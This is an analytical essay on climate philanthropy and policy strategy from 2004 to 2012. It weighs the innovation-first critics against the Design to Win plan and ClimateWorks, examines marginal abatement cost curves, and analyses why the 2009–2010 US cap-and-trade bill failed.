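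The critics were partly right, since Founders Pledge's grantee Clean Tomorrow has more recently been asking Congress for the same $25 billion, now by 2030. But Congress did pass very large clean energy subsidies in 2022, although it later repealed part of them, and it has never passed a national carbon price. The economist James Stock ended up close to the Breakthrough position. In *Climate Change, Climate Policy, and Economic Growth* (2019), he argued that economists should concentrate on policies that drive low-carbon innovation because of the political limits on carbon pricing.

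### Energy for poor countries

The Hartwell authors based their second step on the Kaya identity, which splits carbon emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (carbon ÷ energy).

No government will campaign for fewer people or lower incomes, which leaves the last two factors, energy efficiency and cleaner energy. Prins and colleagues expected world energy use to triple by 2050. If emissions must halve while energy use triples, the carbon released per unit of energy has to fall by 83% (the paper prints 87%). If energy use only doubles, the cut is still 75%. They concluded that the world needs almost entirely new energy sources in either case.

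World energy use would have to grow about 2.8% a year to triple in 40 years, and it has since grown at roughly half that rate. If that pace continues, energy use in 2050 will be about 1.7 times its 2010 level, and halving emissions will require cutting carbon per unit of energy by about 71%. The forecast was much too high, but a lower one leads to nearly the same conclusion.

The political half of the claim has held up better. The ecomodernists wrote in 2015 that any conflict between climate mitigation and development would "continue to be resolved resoundingly in favor of the latter", and they defended a new coal plant in Bangladesh, arguing that it would save lives. China has since built more wind and solar power than any other country, but it has also kept building coal plants. Shellenberger and colleagues deserve some credit for predicting in 2008 that China would adopt clean energy once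 it became cheap and Chinese firms profited from selling it, and that lowering the cost might require Chinese manufacturing.

### Were the tools already good enough?

Shellenberger and colleagues used government cost forecasts to calculate the carbon price each technology would need to compete with coal. Most of their results don't match the electricity costs in the same table, apparently because the team subtracted a coal price of 5.44 cents instead of 4.84. The last column below corrects this.

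| Source of electricity | Forecast cost in 2010 (cents per kWh) | Carbon price needed, as published ($ per ton of CO2) | Carbon price needed, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Geothermal | 6.19 | 8 | 14 |
| Wind | 6.67 | 13 | 19 |
| Solar thermal | 14.22 | 92 | 98 |
| Solar panels | 25.83 | 220 | 220 |

By these figures, solar power was far too expensive, but wind was not. Even the corrected figure of $19, not adjusted for inflation, is below today's worldwide average carbon price of $21. The table leaves out the cost of storage and new power lines, which Shellenberger and colleagues raise separately. Including those costs would make wind look more expensive.

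The best-known opposing case had appeared two months before the 2004 essay. Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow of Princeton argued that the world could hold its emissions level for 50 years with technology already in use. According to Princeton University's *Technology already exists to stabilize global warming* (2004), the world then emitted 7 billion tons of carbon a year and was on course to emit 14 billion by 2054. Pacala and Socolow divided the difference into seven "stabilization wedges". Each wedge was a technology or conservation measure that would start from zero and grow to avoid 1 billion tons a year by 2054, for a total of 25 billion tons over the 50 years. They listed 15 candidates, of which the world needed seven. They agreed that revolutionary technology would matter after 2054 and wanted research on it to start immediately. But Socolow (2004), in *Stabilization Wedges*, told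 a UN climate meeting that a lack of technological readiness was no excuse for inaction.

That remark was aimed at the Bush administration, which, as Socolow (2011) recalled in *Wedges reaffirmed*, was claiming at the time that the available tools were unsuited to the job. Joe Romm, who had run the Department of Energy office responsible for most federal research on carbon-free technology, accused Shellenberger and Nordhaus of helping the same cause. In Grist's *Debunking Shellenberger & Nordhaus*, he argued that breakthroughs in energy almost never happen, and that rich countries' emissions had to peak within a decade, too soon to wait for any. David Hawkins made the economic case in *"A Manifesto for a New Environmentalism" Misses the Mark*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group. He wrote that companies would invest more than $20 trillion in energy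 by 2030, and that a declining cap on emissions would steer that money towards clean technology faster than any government programme could by itself. He called choosing between today's technology and tomorrow's a "false choice".

The charge of delay is unfair to Shellenberger and Nordhaus's proposal, since they wanted $300 billion spent quickly, part of it on equipment that already existed. Romm's better point was that a politician who opposes any limit on emissions could use their message to safely praise future breakthroughs and then decline to fund them.

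The growth of solar power since then supports part of each side's argument. One of the wedges called for 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels, about 700 times the capacity of 2004, and the world had passed that total by 2025, some 30 years early. The panels were improved versions of a familiar product, so Romm was right that breakthroughs weren't needed. But they spread because they had become cheap, as the Breakthrough camp said they must. Matthew Nisbet's *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) cites a study which found that the 99% fall in panel prices since the early 1990s depended on early public research and on government policies that created markets. This counts more against *The Hartwell Paper* than against what Shellenberger and Nordhaus argued in 2008, because the paper doubted that governments could keep up heavy solar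 subsidies in places like Germany, and those subsidies helped to bring the price down.

In *The Zombie Climate Wedges*, Pielke (2011) pointed out that emissions had been growing considerably faster than Pacala and Socolow assumed, so seven wedges were too few. Socolow raised the number to nine that year, according to National Geographic's *Climate change mitigation caught between a wedge and a hard place*. The path that Pacala and Socolow wanted the world to leave rises in a straight line from 7 billion tons in 2004 to 14 billion in 2054. It passes through 9.8 billion in 2024, when actual emissions from fossil fuels were about 10 billion. The world is still close to that path, even though it has scaled up much of what it knew how to do. Defenders of the wedges can fairly reply that the plan assumed governments would act decisively, and most did not.

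### The case for nuclear power and carbon capture

Ecomodernists disagreed with most environmental groups about which technologies to back. Their manifesto dismissed most renewables as needing too much land to power a growing world, except for a future generation of solar cells with cheap storage. It otherwise favoured nuclear power, because a small site can supply a great deal of electricity at any hour. The Hartwell Paper pointed to France and Sweden, which had decarbonised further than any other country. Sweden had done so with hydropower and France with nuclear reactors, which it had built for energy security. Carbon capture, which traps the carbon dioxide from a power plant or factory so that operators can store it underground, appealed because it could in principle clean up the hundreds of coal plants that China and India were building anyway.

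The manifesto acknowledged that existing reactors were unlikely to spread fast enough and relied instead on safer and cheaper designs. Those designs have so far added very little power, while carbon capture projects capture well under 1% of global emissions. Most of the growth in low-carbon power has come from wind and from ordinary solar panels, which the manifesto had said would need "substantial innovation". The case for nuclear power and carbon capture is now strongest for the last part of decarbonization. Nisbet reports that experts saw a path to 80% renewable electricity in the United States, with the final 20% likely to need such technologies.

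### Who paid for the argument

The Nathan Cummings Foundation in New York had a part in most of these texts. It paid for the research and writing of *Fast, Clean, & Cheap*, and its environment director, Peter Teague, wrote the foreword to *The Death of Environmentalism*. The foundation also helped to fund the Hartwell meeting and paper, along with the Fondation Hoffmann in Geneva and two Japanese trade associations, one for steelmakers and one for carmakers. The steel association's representative was one of the paper's 14 authors, and the paper presents his industry's efficiency work as a model. Steelmakers had a lot to lose from a high carbon price. The acknowledgements name the funders but not the amounts they gave, and Prins noted that the funders did not necessarily endorse the paper.

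Nisbet examined 2,502 grants worth $556 million that 19 large foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. About $140 million went to promoting renewable energy and efficiency, and $151 million to communication and mobilisation. The foundations spent little on the technologies ecomodernists favoured. Carbon capture received $1.3 million, or about 0.2% of the total, and no grants went to keeping nuclear plants open or developing new reactors. These figures do not show the size of the Breakthrough Institute's own budget.

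Some of the large funders later moved towards the critics' position. The Hewlett Foundation began supporting groups that promote carbon capture and advanced nuclear power to conservatives, and in 2018 the MacArthur Foundation said it would fund work on both technologies.

### Where the critics went next

Shellenberger, who made the argument with Nordhaus, later left the Breakthrough Institute to campaign for nuclear power and then became a journalist, writing mostly about other subjects. Nordhaus stayed, and by 2025 he was arguing that climate change was unlikely to be catastrophic. This went well beyond their original argument, which accepted that climate change was dangerous but disputed how to address it. Hamilton had warned in *The Technofix Is In* (2015) that the ecomodernists were looking for good news to soften what scientists were telling them.

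Pielke, now at the American Enterprise Institute, has changed his views least. In an April 2026 column, he still presented the iron law as a limit on policy design and recommended cheap energy from every source, including oil and gas, along with steady gains in efficiency and innovation. He also reported a conclusion by the energy policy scholar David Hart that complicates the older programme. Hart argues that because China already leads in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, basic research and support for start-ups will no longer be enough for American firms to compete. He wants the government to use fiscal, regulatory, informational and diplomatic tools as well, but only in a few fields where the United States has a real advantage.

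## Design to Win and the founding of ClimateWorks, 2007–2008

The Hewlett, Packard, Doris Duke, Joyce and Oak foundations and the Energy Foundation paid California Environmental Associates to work out where donors could do the most about global warming. *Design to Win*, the report they received in August 2007, concluded that the world already had most of the technology it needed, and that donors should mainly work on getting governments to put it to use. The consultants' scientific advisers included Robert Socolow and David Hawkins, who had both argued against waiting for breakthroughs. The following year, Shellenberger and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that clean technology cost too much to replace fossil fuels.

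### From 30 billion tonnes to 11 billion

Design to Win worked backwards from a limit of 2°C of warming, which many experts regarded as a dangerous threshold. Staying below it meant keeping greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to no more than the equivalent of about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and they had already reached about 430. Forecasters expected the world to emit roughly 60 billion tonnes a year by 2030, and it would have to cut at least 30 billion tonnes from that to stay within the limit.

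The consultants then added up published estimates of how much each part of the economy could cut emissions by 2030 for less than $100 a tonne. Power stations could cut 6 billion tonnes. Industry, buildings and forestry could each cut about 4 billion, with smaller amounts from transport, farming and waste. The total came to about 25 billion tonnes, all from technology and practices that already existed. The consultants labelled the other 5 billion "unknown".

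No group of foundations could work on all of this, so the consultants narrowed the list with three filters. They gave priority to preventing lock-in, which means committing the world to future emissions by building long-lived plants, buildings and roads. China was then building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants a week, and each would run for more than 50 years. To avoid lock-in, the consultants also put new buildings ahead of old ones, because insulating a wall costs much less during construction than afterwards.

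The cost filter removed options from the middle of the price range. The cheapest measures stayed on the list because something other than price was holding them back. For example, a landlord has little reason to buy an efficient refrigerator if the tenants pay the electricity bill. Carbon capture, among the most expensive measures, stayed because donors could press for policies that would bring its cost down. But many mid-priced efficiency improvements dropped out because a carbon price would make them worthwhile without help from donors. The consultants were confident that such a price was coming, and wrote that the question in America and Europe was "when" and "how".

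The last filter was geographic. The United States, the European Union, China and India had nearly half of the world's potential emissions cuts, so the consultants concentrated on those four, and on the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia for forests. The measures that passed the earlier filters could cut emissions by about 16 billion tonnes worldwide. About 11 billion tonnes of those cuts, a little over a third of the original target, were in the chosen regions.

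### What the plan would have cost

Officials at 28 foundations told the consultants what they were already spending, which came to about $210 million a year. After asking experts how much more work each cause needed, the consultants estimated that donors should give another $525–660 million a year. The table below groups their budget lines, with shares based on the midpoint of each range.

| Purpose | Extra giving needed per year ($ million) | Share of total (%) | Cut in 2030 in the chosen places (billion tonnes) |
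|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 130–150 | 23.6 | 1.8 |
| Buildings and appliances | 120–140 | 21.9 | 2.3 |
| Transport | 100–130 | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| Winning strong carbon policy | 60–70 | 11.0 | not estimated |
| Alternatives to coal power | 45–60 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Carbon capture for coal plants | 30–40 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Groundwork for carbon policy | 20–30 | 4.2 | not estimated |
| Funding for and cooperation on key technologies | 10–20 | 2.5 | not estimated |
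| Tropical forests | 10–20 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 525–660 | 100 | 10.6 |

The consultants considered more than the cost per tonne when advising donors. Forest protection needed about $7.5 million a year from donors for each billion tonnes of emissions avoided, while a programme to reduce driving, included under transport, needed about $225 million. The consultants expected carbon markets to pay for most of the forest protection, so donors only had to help set those markets up.

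The plan also projected much smaller emissions cuts per dollar than the same report credited to past grants. At $600 million a year from 2007 to 2030, donors would spend nearly $14 billion to cut emissions by 11 billion tonnes in 2030, or 0.8 tonnes per dollar. By the same measure, the Energy Foundation's successes had cut between 17 and 507 tonnes per dollar. The consultants must either have expected future grants to work far less well or have applied a heavy discount that they did not explain.

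### Why technology got so little

The premise about existing technology explains most of this split. If 25 of the 30 billion tonnes could come from equipment already on the market, more invention would not remove the main obstacles, which were landlords with no reason to buy better refrigerators, utilities that earned more by selling more power, and governments that let people pollute for free. Donors could address these through building codes, utility reform, efficiency standards and carbon caps, so most of the money went to those policies.

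The consultants expected new technology to be needed later. They divided the century into a "don't lose" period until 2017 for donors to fight lock-in, a period until 2030 for spreading known solutions, and a period until 2100 for developing complete ones. They also expected carbon caps to push companies to invent new technology, so some of the money for carbon policy was indirectly meant for technology.

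A weakness in this reasoning is that the technology line received about a fortieth of the budget, although the unidentified 5 billion tonnes made up a sixth of the target. Research can take decades to pay off, which is a reason to start early if the world will need the results after 2030.

The small technology budget could still have had a significant effect, because it was largely for innovation advocacy. Its two strategies were to press for more public research and to help demonstrate and spread low-carbon technology. An extra $15 million a year would have added little to research spending, but it could have paid for a serious campaign to raise public budgets.

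For carbon capture, the consultants similarly wanted donors to campaign for research money and for rules that would push utilities to install the equipment. They also wanted donors to pay for maps of underground storage sites and to "facilitate" the financing of five to ten commercial-scale plants. Donors could not have paid for the plants themselves, because a single plant can cost about $1 billion.

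In a 2011 passage that Pielke (2011) quoted on his blog, Nisbet argued that the consultants had treated climate change as a conventional environmental problem that needed only market incentives and public will, which left comparatively little money for government's role in developing technology. The budget supports his point about technology funding. His description of the consultants' approach is a little unfair, because they wrote that more than 30% of the essential emissions cuts would cost more than the likely carbon price, and they gave most of the money to regulating particular industries.

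### A billion dollars and a grid

Hewlett set up ClimateWorks in 2008 to carry out the plan. The foundation committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, according to Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. Its grant record, *ClimateWorks Foundation*, lists $461 million in general support for five years, awarded on 21 July 2008. The McKnight Foundation of Minnesota added $100 million over five years, according to Meersman's (2009) *McKnight to Join International Battle on Climate Change*.

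Packard was the third founder, and its share is less certain. Hewlett Foundation puts the three commitments at more than $1.1 billion, which implies about $500 million from Packard. But Philanthropy Roundtable's *Designed to Win Climate Policy Fights* reports that Packard gave $40–60 million a year, and at that rate $500 million would take eight to twelve years. The pledge is usually described as more than $1 billion over five years, but that period may therefore be too short. ClimateWorks had nonetheless received $1.3 billion by early 2018, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018).

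Even on the five-year version, $200 million a year was only a third of the extra giving that *Design to Win* called for, but it was enough to roughly double climate philanthropy.

Hal Harvey, who had helped oversee *Design to Win* for Hewlett, became chief executive. He told the New York Times that ClimateWorks had the world's best data on preventing climate change and that "everything is ranked by magnitude, location, and sector".

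Much of that ranking came from the consulting firm McKinsey. ClimateWorks paid it nearly $45 million, mainly for a strategy to cut emissions as far as possible by 2030, according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). The same amount would have covered the technology line in the *Design to Win* budget for three years. The strategists drew a grid of six regions and five economic sectors and estimated how much emissions could be cut in each square. Harvey sketched a simpler version for the staff, who called it the “Sudoku”.

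ClimateWorks Foundation's *2011 Annual Report* included a later version of the table, with more sectors and a row for the rest of the world. It listed potential emissions cuts of 9.6 billion tonnes a year by 2030 for China, 3.6 billion for the United States and 2.2 billion for the European Union. The potential cuts totaled 32.8 billion tonnes. ClimateWorks concentrated on the combinations of sector and region that accounted for 21.6 billion of these, though its own goal was still 11 billion.

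By then ClimateWorks thought the world needed to cut 31 billion tonnes, so the "unknown" part of the 2007 target had nominally disappeared, although the two totals may have been calculated using different cost limits. Still, a funder who trusted the grid had even less reason to pay for new technology.

ClimateWorks passed its money to two kinds of organisation that *Design to Win* had recommended: regional foundations and "best practice networks". The regional foundations knew the local politics and made grants to local groups. The Energy Foundation filled this role in the United States, and its Beijing-based programme did so in China. New bodies such as the Shakti Sustainable Energy Foundation in India and the European Climate Foundation covered other regions, and the Climate and Land Use Alliance worked on forests. Each best practice network employed specialists in one sector, many of them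 former regulators, who could advise governments anywhere. CLASP, which had worked on China's clothes-washer standard, became the network for appliances.

Car standards show how the two were supposed to work together. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the network for vehicles, analysed the cost of making American cars more efficient and then adapted the work for Europe. ClimateWorks Foundation reports that its European affiliate used the analysis to rebut carmakers' claims about cost, and that in 2012 the European Commission proposed a limit of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for new cars. This is ClimateWorks's own account of its influence, but it is at least plausible, since a regulator can reuse the engineering even when the politics are different.

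The structure put many decisions under one strategy. ClimateWorks made 370 grants from 2008 to 2011, and the network as a whole had made more than 2,500 by the time the annual report came out. ClimateWorks Foundation's *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) describes the original purpose as pooling philanthropic money and redistributing it through a formal network. The founders extended the Energy Foundation's model to most of the world's large emitters.

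### How a cost curve ranks the options

The Sudoku was based on a McKinsey marginal abatement cost curve, and the authors of *Design to Win* had used similar curves. CEA Consulting, as California Environmental Associates now calls itself, says its analysts used them to rank investments by how much they could cut emissions. The curve starts from a simple calculation for each option:

cost per tonne = (yearly cost of the clean option − yearly cost of the usual one) ÷ tonnes avoided per year.

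Suppose an efficient refrigerator costs an extra $5 for each year of its life but saves $10 of electricity a year. If generating that electricity would have released a tenth of a tonne of carbon dioxide, avoiding those emissions costs −$50 a tonne, so the owner saves money by cutting them. If capturing carbon at a coal plant adds $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour and avoids 0.8 tonnes, the cost is $50 a tonne.

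To draw a marginal abatement cost curve, an analyst represents each measure for cutting emissions as a block, as wide as the tonnes it could avoid and as high as its cost per tonne, and lines the blocks up from cheapest to most expensive. The analyst then selects measures from the left until their widths add up to the target. The height of the last block selected is roughly the carbon price needed to meet the target. *Design to Win* included a curve for buildings, from the Swedish power company Vattenfall, on which lighting, insulation and other improvements paid for themselves.

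Curves like this are useful to a funder who doesn't know where to begin. They show that motors and building codes matter, though few donors find them exciting. They also make it harder to spend millions on something that could never cut much carbon. Savings that people pass up suggest a barrier that a regulation might remove. Some of these savings may be illusory, however, if the analyst has left out drawbacks such as the disruption of insulating an occupied house.

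The curve works badly when options affect one another. In the refrigerator example, suppose the grid becomes twice as clean. The refrigerator now avoids only a twentieth of a tonne for the same $5 saving, so its cost goes from −$50 to −$100 a tonne, and it moves up the ranking because it does less for the climate. Careful analysts can avoid counting the same tonne twice, and these analysts tried to. *Design to Win* counted 3.7 billion tonnes of electricity savings under buildings and industry and left them out of the power sector. ClimateWorks put plus signs instead of numbers in its climate policy column, because a cap on emissions would work through cuts already listed elsewhere. This was sound accounting, but it left carbon caps, one of the funders' biggest bets, without a figure.

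The cost curve also leaves out learning. A block's height is the cost of an option at one time, usually assuming that buying it doesn't change the price. But the best reason to buy an expensive technology early is that doing so makes it cheaper for everyone else, and the curve doesn't show that benefit. ClimateWorks Foundation reported in 2012 that solar panel prices had fallen 75% in about three years, so any ranking based on 2008 prices was soon badly out of date. The cost filter in *Design to Win* did allow for falling costs, but its main example was carbon capture.

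A cost curve can help a funder estimate the sum at stake in the leverage formula, but not how far a grant would change the odds of success. Two equally cheap reductions have the same height on the curve, even if nobody opposes one and the other would put a coal company out of business. The consultants made their political judgements separately, and none of the tables includes the chance that a policy would pass. They set aside nuclear power as "polarizing" and decided not to seek emissions caps in China and India, but they treated an American cap as nearly settled.

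### What happened to coal, carbon capture and solar power

The warning about Chinese coal was right. China now generates more than twice as much power from coal as it did in 2007 and has kept building plants that could run for decades. The consultants were too pessimistic about the United States. By 2012 utilities had announced that they would close 68 coal plants by 2015 because, according to ClimateWorks Foundation, upgrading old plants cost more than switching to gas or renewables. American coal generation has since fallen by roughly two-thirds from its 2007 level. A new coal plant locks in 50 years of emissions only if nothing cheaper replaces it and no regulator or campaigner forces it to close.

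Carbon capture fell far short of the consultants' hopes. They wanted it to be practical in the United States, China and India within ten years, and counted on it to capture 1.3 billion tonnes from coal plants in four places by 2030. By the end of 2017, the world had two commercial-scale coal power units with capture equipment, one in Canada and one in Texas. In 2025, all the world's capture projects, most of them outside the power industry, could handle around 50 million tonnes a year.

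Donors did not carry out the plan's carbon capture campaign, at least in the United States. *Design to Win* called for $30–40 million a year for carbon capture, or $150–200 million over five years. The 19 large foundations that Nisbet studied gave $1.3 million for it from 2011 through 2015. So the record doesn't show whether the proposed campaign would have worked.

But Design to Win underestimated solar power. It called its estimates for renewables conservative, but also said that even the most optimistic scenarios would not displace enough coal. It expected all renewables, together with switching from coal to gas, to cut worldwide emissions by 2.3 billion tonnes in 2030. The 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels installed worldwide by 2025 can produce about 2.3 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. If all of that replaced coal power, it would avoid about 2 billion tonnes of emissions, so solar alone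 may have nearly reached the 2030 figure five years early. This is an upper estimate, because some of those panels would have been installed anyway and much of their output met new demand.

Solar panels and carbon capture were both existing technologies in 2007, but that label did not help donors predict which would become cheap. The consultants favoured policies that helped solar, such as renewable portfolio standards, and gave alternatives to coal a somewhat larger budget than carbon capture. But they saw these policies mostly as a way to deploy clean power, and paid less attention to how far deployment could cut its price.

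The consultants' assumption about carbon pricing mattered more than any of these forecasts, because they had used it to decide which measures donors could ignore. Europe kept its carbon market, and the price eventually rose high enough to pay for many mid-priced measures. In the United States, the consultants had left those measures to a national carbon price, which Congress never enacted.

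## The defeats of 2009–2010 and how funders explained them

*Design to Win* treated an American carbon price as nearly settled, but that price depended on a bill that Congress took up in 2009. The House passed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. Donors then spent years arguing about what they had got wrong.

### A deal with business

In 1990 Congress set up an emissions trading system for the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. The system had support from both parties and cut pollution at a lower cost than expected. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) explains how environmentalists tried to repeat that success with carbon dioxide. In January 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and a few similar groups joined more than two dozen chief executives in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Each member organisation paid $100,000 a year, and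 together they negotiated the details of a cap-and-trade bill, including which industries would get free permits.

The sponsors needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states would oppose any cap. They expected the business members to win those Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013).

Foundations and rich donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into preparing for climate legislation, by Skocpol's estimate. The foundations included Hewlett, Packard, McKnight, the Energy Foundation and the Sea Change Foundation. Nisbet counts $368 million from the *Design to Win* funders from 2008 to 2011, but that total also includes work on coal plants, renewable energy and diplomacy. Much of the money for the bill went to expert staff, policy design and public education, which foundations could support without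 owing the tax on lobbying.

In late June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. The bill would have failed if four of those Republicans had voted no.

In the Senate, opponents could block the bill unless 60 of the 100 members agreed to proceed. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that had emerged in February, confronted Democrats at public meetings over climate and health care. Opponents ran advertisements claiming that "cap and tax" would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. Senators drafted several compromises, and some negotiators were willing to end the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, which angered groups on the left. No version came close to 60 votes, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the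 effort in July 2010.

The Copenhagen climate summit had failed by then. USCAP's supporters had hoped for a signed law before the summit opened in December 2009, so the United States could lead the negotiations. ClimateWorks had invested heavily in both the bill and the treaty, according to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*. American negotiators arrived with only a House bill, and governments left with a short political accord under which countries listed voluntary targets. A law might have strengthened the American offer, but the talks also stalled over how to divide the cuts between rich and developing countries, a dispute American donors could do little about.

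### The Republican party and the missing votes

Most of the explanations that followed supported what their backers already wanted to fund. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which had funded much of the work arguing for innovation first, gave Nisbet a grant for a 2011 report that recommended more money for energy innovation. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for research into the climate movement's failure, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists local groups fighting pipelines and a coal-export terminal among the fund's grantees. These explanations may still be right, but they need to be checked against what happened in Congress.

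Many of the campaign's leaders blamed the recession, or said President Obama should have put climate ahead of health care. Skocpol tests both claims against health reform, an equally sweeping bill that the same Congress passed in March 2010, in the same weak economy. Obama had also helped round up House votes for the climate bill months before he did so for health care. The recession may still have lost the climate bill some votes. Loewentheil, in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, argues that it made people more sensitive to energy prices and so reinforced the scare campaigns, though he doesn't think defeat was inevitable.

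There is better evidence that Republican opposition was decisive. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. Democrats' average lead over Republicans grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 by 2000 and 73.5 by 2010. Skocpol faults USCAP's environmentalists for missing a trend visible in their own movement's scorecards. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* replies that much of the political and journalistic elite had missed it too.

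Republican voters' views shifted later than their representatives' did. The voters' doubts about global warming rose sharply from 2006 to 2008, mostly before the recession took hold and Obama took office. Fox News began regularly presenting climate science as a hoax in February 2007, and Skocpol thinks such coverage influenced millions of conservatives. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) is more cautious, and treats as certain only that the changes in coverage and opinion coincided.

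By 2010 a Republican who compromised risked losing his seat. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade, lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate. John McCain had sponsored two cap-and-trade bills, but he faced a primary challenge from the right and stopped supporting the policy.

The sponsors would have struggled to get 60 votes in the Senate even without this pressure. Ten Democrats had voted against McCain's first bill in 2003. Democrats and their independent allies held 60 seats at their peak in 2009–2010, so if ten had defected again, the sponsors would have needed ten Republicans, and only six had voted for the 2003 bill.

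It is harder to show that conservative donors caused the shift. Drawing on the sociologist Robert Brulle and the journalist Jane Mayer, Nisbet reports that libertarian-leaning foundations gave conservative groups more than $550 million during the 2000s. That is about $55 million a year for fighting most kinds of regulation, compared with about $92 million a year from the *Design to Win* funders for climate work. The conservative figure excludes industry lobbying, and Skocpol believes the bill's opponents spent far more overall. Brulle thinks the important difference was that environmentalists spent most of their money on developing solutions, while their opponents spent all of theirs on politics and public opinion.

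### Would a popular movement have passed the bill?

The journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley found in *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013) that very little of the campaign's money went to grassroots groups. Skocpol makes the same criticism by comparing the climate campaign with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations. The table uses her figures.

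| New organisation | Cause | Active from | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Climate Protection, founded by Al Gore | Climate | 2006 | $80–100 million a year | Advertising, with some field organisers |
| USCAP | Climate | 2007 | $100,000 a year from each member | Negotiating a bill |
| Clean Energy Works | Climate | Summer 2009 | About $50 million for advertising | Advertising, with about 200 organisers in 28 states |
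| Health Care for America Now | Health reform | 2008 | $47 million over two years | Organising local groups in dozens of states |

The climate campaign had enough money to organise, but it started late and spent most of its publicity budget on advertisements. The advertisements promoted climate action in general and seldom covered what a bill would do for the public. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans polled said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

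The health coalition received its first large grants in early 2008 and had organised in dozens of states well before Obama took office. In January 2010 Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat in a special election in Massachusetts. The coalition later dropped its main demand, a public insurance plan, and pressed House Democrats to pass the bill without it. When the climate bill faltered that spring, climate advocates had no comparable network to push for a fallback.

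The comparison with health reform is useful, but it doesn't show that a movement would have saved the climate bill. Health reform passed the Senate without any Republican votes, so its supporters only had to hold Democrats together. A climate coalition would have had to win over coal-state Democrats, or Republicans who feared a primary challenge. The health coalition's influence is also uncertain, because the Washington insiders Skocpol and a colleague interviewed dismissed its importance. Skocpol may be right that climate advocates need a mass movement to succeed over a decade, but the outcome in one Congress is too little evidence to tell.

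Others wanted more grassroots funding for reasons of fairness as well as strategy. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), a watchdog group, found that 15% of environmental grant dollars from 2007 to 2009 went to work classified as benefiting marginalised communities. NCRP's *Growing Resources for Climate Justice Grassroots* reported that only 11% went to social justice strategies such as advocacy and community organising. Skocpol objected that the committee wanted a fixed share for small justice groups almost regardless of whether they could help pass climate policy.

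### The wrong technologies, or too few bets?

The innovation-first camp thought the funders had put too much faith in carbon pricing and renewable energy. Some of its members also argued that excluding nuclear power and carbon capture had made compromise with conservatives harder. The Senate record offers little support for the second argument. McCain and his Democratic co-sponsor, Joe Lieberman, added support for new technology, including nuclear power, to their 2005 bill, and it received 38 votes, down from 43 in 2003. The Senate negotiators of 2010 also offered help for nuclear power but ended up without Republican support.

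The camp had a better case on public investment. The same Congress put a lot of money into clean energy through the economic stimulus law of February 2009, so spending was easier to pass than a carbon price, at least in an emergency. The Senate's failure to vote is not evidence for or against the idea that renewables could replace fossil fuels by themselves.

Teles and Schmitt, who had written about how hard it is to evaluate advocacy, were among those who objected to the planning itself. In Nisbet's summary of this criticism, funders who design a solution in detail and back only a few routes to it underestimate how complex politics is, and would do better with "spread betting" across more organisations and strategies.

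A single defeat can't prove them right, because a well-chosen grant can still fail. Paul Brest, Hewlett's president when it founded ClimateWorks, considered the grants to ClimateWorks especially risky given the organisation's goals, according to Bridgespan's *Define "big bet"* (2013).

But the funders could have seen in advance that too many of their plans depended on the same bill. *Design to Win* had left many mid-priced emissions cuts to a carbon price, and American leadership in Copenhagen was supposed to follow from the bill. Funders needed some projects that could succeed even if Congress did nothing. Supporting more organisations would not have been enough if they all worked for the same bill.

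### Closing coal plants one at a time

The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign worked with local groups against individual coal plants, so it didn't need 60 votes in the Senate. A defeat in one state did not stop it from winning in another. Its success fits Skocpol's argument for organising outside Washington, but it could also mean that a single utility is easier to influence than the Senate.

Cheap natural gas also helped the campaign. Fracking, which releases gas from shale rock, lowered the price of gas power and made old coal plants expensive to keep running by comparison. According to Skocpol, experts gave cheap gas as the main reason American carbon dioxide emissions fell to a 20-year low in early 2012. The Sierra Club was meanwhile campaigning to restrict fracking in several states. If those restrictions had limited supply enough to raise gas prices, the coal plants it was targeting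 would have become more profitable.

Drake and York's study of coal units comes closest to separating the campaign's effect from that of cheap gas. They estimated the campaign's effect, about two years per targeted unit, from differences between units. But gas prices fell for nearly every plant at once, leaving few differences to measure, which may be why they found no effect from the level of gas prices. Their result is therefore better evidence that the campaign mattered than that cheap gas did not.

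The two pressures also reinforced each other. If an old coal plant earns its owner $20 million a year more than switching to gas would, neither a lawsuit that adds $15 million a year in pollution-control costs nor a fall in gas prices that reduces the plant's advantage by $10 million a year will close it alone. Together they remove $25 million a year, which is enough to close the plant, and there is no correct way to split the credit between them.

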